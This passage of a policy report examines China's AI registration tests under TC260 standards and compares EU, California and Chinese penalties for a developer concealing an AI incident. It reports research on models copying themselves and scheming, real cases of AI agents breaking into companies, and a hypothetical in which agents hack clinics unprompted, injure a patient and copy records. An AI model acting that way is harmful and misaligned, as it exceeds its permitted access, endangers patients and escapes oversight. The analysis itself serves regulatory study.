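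The regulators thus have enough power to stop almost any AI service in China, and the DiDi case showed that they will use it against a national champion. They have yet to show that they can find a dangerous capability that users cannot see. Registration requires a security assessment before launch, but the published sanctions contain no evidence that anyone looked for such a capability. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said that it would speed up work on a national AI law. That law could set its own fines for AI developers, so regulators would not have to rely on those in laws on networks and personal data.

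## China's testing system: TC260 standards, CAICT and the new AI safety bodies

Chinese officials test public chatbots before launch as part of registration, so they would most likely check for dangerous capabilities at that stage. The national rules don't specify most of the steps, but Guangzhou's city government describes them in more detail in its guide to registering algorithms and large models.

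### One chatbot's route to a registration number

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. It goes through six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and receives a registration form.
2. It gathers its papers, which include a description of the model and its training data, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label its data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
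3. It assesses the service itself, writes a safety report and sets up test accounts.
4. It sends all of this to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model falls short, the company adjusts it, or the papers, in line with the office's comments and applies again.
6. The CAC in Beijing reviews the papers a second time and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a registration number or sends the company back to the start.

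The company has to supply two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters and one without, which lets officials see how much of the chatbot's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from software that screens the answers. Article 19 of the 2023 Interim Measures gives officials a legal basis for asking, since it requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical support.

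Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement over whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, at least for models that a company has trained itself, since the company gets its number only after two rounds of official review.

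Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. The lawyers described repeated rounds in which a company fine-tuned its model until the CAC was satisfied. One said it was hardly possible to fail, because a rejected company adjusts its model and tries again, though some may do so for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes. Some of the lawyers believed it had outsourced tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not learn which ones. The CAC had not disclosed what its testers ask, though everyone interviewed expected prohibited content to come first.

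### The number of registered services

By 31 October 2026 the CAC had registered 1,245 generative AI services, according to its notice of 20 November. Another 955 applications had been listed locally, a lighter procedure for products that call an already registered model through a programming interface. The Guangzhou guide exempts these products from the safety report.

| Date | Registered services | Listed applications |
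|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Bit Wise reports the first figure, which comes from the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the growth during that year, and the 2024 figures are derived from these. The August 2026 figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), according to which the totals count neither models nor companies.

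The CAC registered 133 services in September and October 2026, about 66 a month, up from an average of 37 in 2025. Beijing officials say one-to-one guidance has cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city accounts for about 30 percent of the country's registered models, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). If filing also takes two months in other provinces, then at the recent rate the authorities have roughly 130 successful applications in progress at any time, plus those that will need another attempt.

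The AI Office, by comparison, could probably run one or two serious evaluations at once. China can test so many services because the tests are fairly short and much the same for each one. Even so, one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering limiting thorough reviews to high-risk models.

### The standard behind the assessment

The self-assessment follows a published text, first issued as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. CSET has translated both, the later one as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are in principle free to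 ignore, but a company that wants to register has good reason to follow this one because its drafters wrote it to support registration and official testing.

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
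|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 | 140 |
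| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It must also update the bank at least once a month.

Two smaller banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. One holds questions that it should refuse. The other holds questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. Without the second bank, a company could pass by having its chatbot decline anything that touched on politics. The tests and pass marks in the 2025 standard are these:

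| Test | Size of the bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, checked by people | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | The same bank | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
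| Training data, checked by people | – | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

TC260-003 used the same percentages. It split the software check of answers into a keyword check and a check by a classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories), each with its own sample of 1,000.

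The 2025 standard sets the 90 percent pass mark for answers as a requirement in its main text, but puts the sample sizes, the question banks and the two refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires the model to refuse extreme questions and answer all others, but gives no percentage. A company whose model refused 93 percent of the questions it should refuse could therefore argue that it complies, though it would still have to convince the officials who test the model.

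Under TC260-003, a company could assess itself or hire an outside agency. For a self-assessment, the legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all had to sign the report. The company had to mark each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". Failing a provision did not automatically end the application, because the company could explain that another measure achieved the same effect or describe how it planned to meet the requirement later.

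The company writes the questions, picks the sample and judges the answers itself, so it could easily fill its question bank with 2,000 undemanding questions. The official tests are the main safeguard against this, because the provincial office can ask its own questions and read the company's bank to see how demanding it is.

### A sample of 1,000 questions

If the company takes 1,000 questions from its bank and has staff read the answers, the 90 percent pass mark means that no more than 100 answers can contain prohibited or harmful material. The refusal tests use 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer, and allow at most 15 errors in each set.

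A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to separate poor models from acceptable ones fairly well on the average across all 31 risks. If the company draws the questions at random from a very large bank, a model that would fail 12 percent of the bank has about a 3 percent chance of passing, and one that would fail 11 percent has about a one in six chance.

It is much less informative about any single risk. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The model could give a harmful answer to all 25 and still pass, because the standard allows 100 failures overall and has no separate pass mark for each risk. The refusal test might not catch this either. Its bank needs only 20 questions on terrorism out of 500, so a sample of 300 would include about 12, and the model can answer 15 wrongly and still pass.

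An average makes sense for the risks the drafters had most in mind. If a chatbot makes an offensive remark in a few percent of difficult cases, that is a nuisance its provider can correct. One complete set of instructions for a biological weapon would matter more than hundreds of such remarks, but the test gives it the same weight as one.

### What a pass reveals about dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. A request for help with a nerve agent could fall under national security, terrorism or the catch-all for other illegal content, but the company does not have to include one in its test. If it does, a refusal counts as a success, even if the model could have given a useful answer. The test therefore does not measure what the model could do if somebody got past its refusals, as a capability evaluation would.

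A tester learns more here from a failure than from a pass. If the model explains in detail how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it has at least some of the knowledge and will share it. A refusal shows only that this wording did not get an answer.

Even on the accounts without content filters, the model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse. A Chinese examiner who wanted to measure hacking skills, as OpenAI did in July 2026, would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the Guangzhou list of application materials does not include one.

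The format is also wrong for the most worrying risks. The tester asks a question and judges the answer, but breaking into a network takes many steps, with tools, over hours, so a chatbot with an excellent score on the 31 risks could still be a very capable hacker. Deception is even harder to test, because a model might behave well when it recognises that it is being tested.

Under the general provisions of TC260's 2024 text, companies were to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this clause was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report how they had complied.

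The 2025 standard dropped the clause but added some technical security requirements. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden faults that a particular input can trigger, and must monitor for attempts to manipulate the model or steal data through it. A new section requires models that run on the user's own device to have a built-in safety module that filters output and keeps logs. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC announced in July 2026 that it had registered seven such services for phones, and it registered three more in September and October.

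The national standard therefore addresses frontier risk less directly than the document it followed. Removing the clause probably changed little in practice, since it had no test attached, but the drafters could have turned this general warning into a measurable requirement instead.

### Who holds the expertise

TC260, the committee behind both texts, brings together officials, researchers and companies. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT. Of the 41 organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, 23 are companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. These companies have to pass the test they helped write, which gives them a reason to choose pass marks that their own products can meet. Standards committees in most countries work this way, because companies know the technology best. Other drafters are closer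 to enforcement, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, also helped to draft both versions. It coordinates the response to cyberattacks and works closely with the CAC, whose website it runs. It is therefore an obvious candidate to carry out the technical tests in registration, but no public source confirms that it does.

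CAICT, MIIT's research and testing institute, is not among the drafters of either text, and its influence comes through the ministry. MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with CAICT as the secretariat. CAICT also hosts the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of AI companies, through which it has run a safety benchmark that scores models on their answers to risky questions. In December 2024, the alliance published safety commitments signed by seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The commitments include testing their models by attacking them.

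CAICT relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for much of this work. In 2023, CAICT and the Chinese AI company SenseTime wrote a report on the trustworthiness of large models, with contributions from Ant, Alibaba and Baidu. The team interviewed developers and users of the models about problems such as security holes, privacy leaks, bias and misuse. A company is more likely to be frank with a partner than with an inspector. But a partner that depends on the company for access may hesitate to publish a damning result, a problem that California's private auditors also face.

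The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does the most visible work on frontier risks. It also develops its own models, so its engineers know how to train and run large systems. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in 2024 under the AI researcher Zeng Yi, studies safety and ethics. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, several institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. They present it as China's counterpart to bodies like the UK's AISI. It is a network of existing institutions and has so far mainly represented China in international discussions.

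According to Merits & Tree, governments signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after China proposed it. The organisation could spread common testing methods, but its access to a Chinese company's model would depend on the Chinese government.

| Body | Position | Can it compel access to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and its provincial offices | Regulator | Yes, before registration and in later inspections |
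| CNCERT | State cybersecurity centre close to the CAC | Not in its own right; could test on the CAC's behalf |
| TC260 | Standards committee | No |
| MIIT's AI standards committee | Standards committee with its secretariat at CAICT | No |
| CAICT | Institute under MIIT | No; tests by agreement or for the ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | No |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute | No |
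| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of institutions | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | International organisation in formation | No, unless member states provide it |

The power to demand access to a model and the skill to test it for dangerous capabilities thus mostly belong to different organizations. The CAC can require a company to give it access to a model, but its published work concerns content. The Shanghai researchers know how to test for hacking skills or self-replication, but can test only models that are publicly available or that a company chooses to share.

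### Chinese tests of frontier risks

The broadest Chinese evaluation is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. The laboratory's researchers tested Chinese and American models for seven risks: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, self-replication, and collusion between agents. They set a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red line, beyond which the developer should suspend development or deployment.

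No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said firmer claims would need more detailed work on the threats.

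The method is similar to the one the AI Office wants from its contractors, with both using scenarios, thresholds and tasks that measure ability. It covers the frontier risks that the registration test leaves out. But the models it was used to test are now old. A year after the laboratory placed every model it tested below the early-warning line for cyber offence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The laboratory also has no authority over developers, so even a red result would not have obliged a company to suspend anything.

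Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied only self-replication. In a December 2024 paper, they tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They gave each model software tools to operate a computer and told it to copy itself. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In a second paper, in March 2025, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

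The team described this as crossing a red line, which overstates the result. The models were following an instruction, on a machine where they already had the files they needed and nobody was trying to stop them. Copying a program and starting it is routine work for an engineer. To be dangerous, a model would need to get its own weights out of a protected server, find somewhere to run and avoid shutdown. The experiments do show that copying and starting a model is no longer very difficult, even for models that anyone can download.

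Yang Min and Pan Xudong, two of the Fudan researchers who tested models for self-replication, are also listed as drafters of the 2025 standard, and their university is one of the drafting organisations. The standard does not mention self-replication, but the drafters can hardly have been unaware of it. They may have judged the methods too immature for a test that hundreds of companies must pass, or the subject irrelevant to most of the services that register, such as customer-service chatbots. Either reason would be defensible, though DeepSeek's next large model might need such a test.

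### Could the same system test for more than content?

According to the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Beijing's top priority in AI regulation is controlling information, and providers have lighter pre-launch duties for other risks. The standard is consistent with this, as at least 850 of the 1,130 mandatory questions are about political values and discrimination. These are also the only risks a provider must cover in its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and its bank of questions the model should refuse.

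Bit Wise nevertheless suggests that the system could become a strong tool against frontier risks, not just a control on content, because the government can already test models before launch and hold them back. Neither the EU nor California has a comparable checkpoint. China could add questions on biological weapons to a standard without passing a new law, and companies are used to giving regulators test accounts and waiting for a decision.

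Some evidence suggests that the authorities are moving in this direction. In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The CAC's 2026 campaign covered data poisoning and open-source models. One of the 133 services registered in September and October offers human-like interaction. Its main danger is emotional dependence, which would not show up in answers to single questions. If the CAC takes the new rules on such services seriously, its testers will have to learn to study behaviour over time, which tests for deception also require.

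The obstacles are mostly practical. Additional questions would only test refusals again. To measure ability, the CAC would need versions of the models that don't refuse, simulated networks for them to attack, and people who understand biological weapons. Its staff are also under pressure to review models faster. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline registration and reduce its cost to companies. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts whether regulators can enforce even the stricter measures already in it in such a competitive industry. Companies register a model only when they want to offer a public service, so the examiners never see models used only in-house.

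Only a few Chinese companies train models close to the frontier. The CAC could keep the present test for ordinary chatbots and send a handful of models a year to the Shanghai AI Laboratory or other specialists, using Article 19 to demand the access they need. That review would take far longer than two months and would delay the releases that China's leaders most want.

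## One concealed incident under the three regimes

No regulator has yet announced a fine against a frontier developer for hiding a dangerous incident, so this section compares the three regimes using a hypothetical incident. Suppose a developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year. In its published safety plan, it promises that a separate team will monitor any agent with strong hacking skills. To meet a launch date, it releases such an agent without the monitoring. A month later, copies of the agent, without being told to, break into the network of a company that runs clinics in Europe, California and China. They disable a system that the doctors rely on, injuring a patient, and copy the medical records of a million people to the developer's servers. The developer's engineers find the records, and its managers decide to tell nobody.

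This scenario favors the regulators. The agent is on sale in all three places, so the developer can't avoid the EU AI Act by arguing that it does not cover models in testing. (In reality, the leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.) The scenario also includes an injury, without which SB 53 would probably not require a report.

### The highest possible fines

The Commission would accuse the developer of failing to reduce a systemic risk and failing to report a serious incident. The developer's breach of its safety plan would be evidence but not a separate offence. Article 101 does not specify whether the Commission can impose the maximum fine twice for two infringements, and the table below uses a single maximum.

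California's attorney general could sue the company for two violations of SB 53, not following its framework and not reporting the incident. A public claim to have followed the framework would be a third violation. Under the UCL, he would argue that the framework misled customers. The total penalty would depend on whether the judge counted one deception or one for each of the million users who had received the company's promise.

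The CAC would probably start with the Cybersecurity Law and, because the agents copied personal data, might also use the Personal Information Protection Law. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar and $1.15 to the euro, the ceilings are:

| Rule | Developer with $20 billion | Share of turnover | Developer with $500 million | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3% or €15 million | $600 million | 3% | $17.3 million | 3.5% |
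| SB 53, two violations | $2 million | 0.01% | None | 0% |
| UCL, one violation | $2,500 | 0.00001% | $2,500 | 0.0005% |
| UCL, a million misled users | $2.5 billion | 12.5% | $2.5 billion | 500% |
| Cybersecurity Law, RMB 10 million | $1.5 million | 0.007% | $1.5 million | 0.3% |
| Personal Information Protection Law, 5% | $1 billion | 5% | $25 million | 5% |

The larger developer takes in $2 million in less than an hour and $600 million in 11 days. The smaller one's revenue is exactly at SB 53's threshold, so it owes nothing, but with one more dollar it could owe $2 million, or 0.4 percent of turnover. In the EU, it could owe a slightly larger share of its turnover than the larger developer, since €15 million is more than 3 percent of $500 million as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar.

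A fine of $2.5 billion would bankrupt the smaller developer, and a judge is unlikely to impose it. The RMB 10 million fine is also unlikely, because it applies only when the consequences are exceptionally severe. One injured patient would more plausibly put the developer in the tier below, where the limit is RMB 2 million (about $294,000).

### The same ceilings for real companies

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's was $4.59 billion, according to its filing for a stock market listing (TheWrap, *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, 2026). The Chinese developer Zhipu is far smaller, with revenue of about RMB 312 million ($46 million) in 2024, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Its revenue has grown since.

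| Developer and period | Turnover | EU ceiling | Two SB 53 violations, as a share | RMB 10 million, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $392 million | 0.015% | 0.011% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $138 million | 0.044% | 0.032% |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | $35 billion | $1.05 billion | 0.006% | 0.004% |
| Zhipu, 2024 | $46 million | $17.3 million | Not covered | 3.2% |

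The Chinese fine would be tiny for OpenAI, but it would be a larger share of Zhipu's turnover than the EU's 3 percent. If Zhipu broke the AI Act on the European market, a €15 million EU fine would equal about 38 percent of its 2024 turnover.

Anthropic appears twice because its revenue is growing so fast that the maximum fine depends heavily on the date of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the fine on turnover "in the preceding financial year". In EU competition law that phrase means the year before the decision, and the Commission would presumably read the AI Act the same way. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third quarter at $16.8 billion. The maximum fine for the same conduct would therefore be $138 million in December 2026 and at least $990 million in January 2027. The Commission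 has five years to decide, which gives it a reason to wait when a company is growing this fast.

The law firm Freshfields' commentary *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* takes turnover to mean that of the whole worldwide group. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so on that reading its maximum fine would be over $12 billion. The Commission would also need a common way to measure revenue, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated theirs differently.

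SB 53's revenue threshold, by contrast, can exclude a leading developer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024. If the law had applied in 2025, its penalty would not have covered Anthropic unless affiliates' revenue had pushed the total above $500 million.

### When hiding the incident pays

A company that reports the break-in may have to withdraw the agent while it adds the missing monitoring. If the agent brings in a quarter of the $20 billion, each week off the market costs almost $100 million in revenue. The gain from concealment is therefore assumed to be $100 million.

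If the AI Office has a one in five chance of learning of the incident and then an even chance of proving its case, it has a 10 percent chance of doing both. Even with the maximum fine, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by that probability) is $60 million, so the developer gains by hiding the incident. If the chance of detection is only one in fifty, the expected penalty falls to $6 million. A fine of $200 million, a third of the maximum, would reduce it further to $2 million.

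Dividing the gain by the fine gives the combined probability at which concealment stops being profitable:

| Fine | Break-even probability for a $100 million gain |
|---|---|
| EU, maximum ($600 million) | 17% |
| EU, a third of the maximum ($200 million) | 50% |
| SB 53, two violations ($2 million) | None: certain punishment would not be enough |
| UCL, one violation ($2,500) | None |
| UCL, a million violations ($2.5 billion) | 4% |
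| Cybersecurity Law, maximum ($1.5 million) | None |
| Personal Information Protection Law, maximum ($1 billion) | 10% |

Even if California caught every developer that hid an incident, SB 53's penalty would not offset a gain of more than $2 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for India's data protection law. With a compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, a company complies if its combined chance of a breach and a sanction is above 2.9 percent. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches, not the size of the fine, limits compliance. That holds for the EU, where the maximum fine is several times the gain, but not for SB 53, whose fine is too small for better detection to help.

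The table assumes that the company keeps its $100 million even if the regulator catches it. If a court also took the gain away, as California seeks from OpenAI, the EU's break-even would fall to 14 percent (100 divided by 700), and SB 53's would be 98 percent. Taking back the profit deters little on its own, because a company that expects to sometimes escape detection still comes out ahead on average.

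Delay reduces the present value of a fine. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a $600 million fine payable in five years is worth about $370 million today, which raises the break-even to 27 percent. But for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, higher turnover in the year before the decision would increase the fine by more than enough to offset this.

### Higher fines or better detection

The economist Gary Becker set out this way of thinking in a 1968 article, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If a company is indifferent to risk, only the expected penalty matters to it. A government could then halve its spending on investigators, accept half the detection rate, double the fine and deter just as much. An underfunded regulator might find this attractive.

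Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. In his model, this happens when offenders like taking risks. According to FindLaw, Brown and Reynolds later showed that this conclusion depends on how the equation is written, in particular on whether the offender keeps the gain. The pattern itself has better support. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the sentence. But most of that research concerns individuals who commit ordinary crimes, whereas a developer has lawyers who can calculate an expected fine.

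The closest evidence on companies comes from price-fixing cartels. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that the American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of catching a cartel in a given year. If the AI Office did as well, and could prove every case, the maximum fine would barely deter the invented developer. Cartels are easier to detect in one way, because any member can confess in return for leniency, while a developer that hides an incident has no partners who could confess. But the victim of the break-in may notice it.

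*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game automated decisions, gives another reason not to rely on severe penalties. Some of the people penalized will be innocent, and the harm to them rises faster than the penalty. In the paper's example, the best penalty does not depend on how much a cheat can gain, so when the gain rises, the authority should detect more cheats instead of punishing them harder. The EU's ceiling, by contrast, grows with turnover. If the gain from hiding an incident and the company's turnover both doubled, the break-even would stay at 17 percent. If the gain doubled but turnover did not, perhaps because a rival was about to release a similar agent, the break-even would rise to 33 percent, and only better detection could make up the difference.

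A break-even probability also shows only when concealment stops being profitable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to limit AI development and might secretly break the agreement. In its main example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A regulator that achieved exactly the 17 percent break-even probability in the invented case would likewise fail to punish about five out of six companies that concealed an incident. That is a poor result if the model is dangerous, even if most companies weigh the risk and report.

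### How the regulators would find out

The developer will not file an incident report, so the clinics are the most obvious source of information. European data protection law normally gives them 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of patients' records, but the clinics might not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone whose. The scientific panel could send the AI Office a qualified alert only if somebody outside the company had connected the break-in to the model. The CAC's pre-launch tests would have come a month too early to detect the break-in.

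Employees who know about the incident are a better source. Suppose there are 40 of them, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling a regulator in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33 percent. If the regulator then has an even chance of proving the case, the combined probability is 17 percent, which is about the break-even point for the EU's maximum fine. If better protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 2 percent, the regulator would hear of the incident 55 percent of the time, and the combined probability would be about 28 percent. These rates are invented, and colleagues do influence each other, but the calculation shows how much a small change in each employee's willingness to report matters.

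SB 53 does not protect a contractor on the monitoring team, who would therefore have more reason to write to the AI Office's anonymous inbox than to California's attorney general. An engineer in China who complained to the CAC might reasonably fear that the company would guess their identity.

After a first tip, the EU AI Office could ask the developer a specific question about the clinics. The developer would then have to admit the incident or give a false answer, which risks a fine just as large. In California, it might resist a subpoena for months, but would face questions under oath if the attorney general sued. Chinese officials could move into its offices, as they did at DiDi.

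### Orders that stop the agent

A fine years later does nothing for other clinics that use the agent. Each regime has orders that could stop it sooner:

| Regime | Strongest order in this case | Who decides | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Keep the agent's model off the market as an interim measure, later withdraw or recall it | Commission | Weeks |
| California | Injunction under the UCL; SB 53 provides none | Superior court | Days for a temporary order with strong evidence, otherwise months |
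| China | Suspend the service and remove its app | CAC and other regulators | Days |

Copied records on the developer's servers would probably be enough evidence for the Commission's interim measures, but the Commission would have to get them first. The Office sent its first formal letters about five weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, and California sued almost four months after it. If Bonta's office had copies of internal messages about the clinics, it could ask a judge for a temporary order much sooner.

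Losing a market can cost a developer more than any fine. If a fifth of the agent's revenue comes from the EU, a ban there costs the developer about $83 million a month, and the loss equals the maximum fine after a little more than seven months. A suspension in China would hurt a Chinese developer far more, since China is probably its main market. An expected-penalty calculation that counts only fines therefore understates the developer's risk wherever a regulator can close its market, especially in China, where the process is quickest.

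### Costs outside the formula

Reputational damage could outweigh all of these figures. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A 1 percent fall in its share price would cost shareholders $13 billion, almost 22 times the maximum EU fine on the invented developer. If that developer were worth as much and expected such a fall, a detection probability of less than 1 percent would be enough to make concealment unprofitable, even with no fine.

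It is unclear whether the price would fall. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion less than four months after revealing that its models had broken into three companies. Customers and investors seem to have forgiven both companies, but both announced the incidents themselves and might have lost more if somebody else had exposed them. Publicity does influence companies in other fields. The economist Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that one press release from the American workplace safety agency about a company's violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have.

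The clinics, the injured patient and the people whose records the agents copied could also sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. If a listed company hid a serious incident, shareholders who bought without knowing about it could also bring claims. None of these people can sue until they know what happened, so their claims depend on detection as much as the regulators' fines do.

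Becker's model also treats the company as one person, but the managers who decide to stay silent do not pay its fines. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, so a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost them about $1.5 billion. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has much less to lose. Only China's regime could penalise such a manager personally. In the EU, the manager may have left the company long before the Commission's five-year time limit expires.
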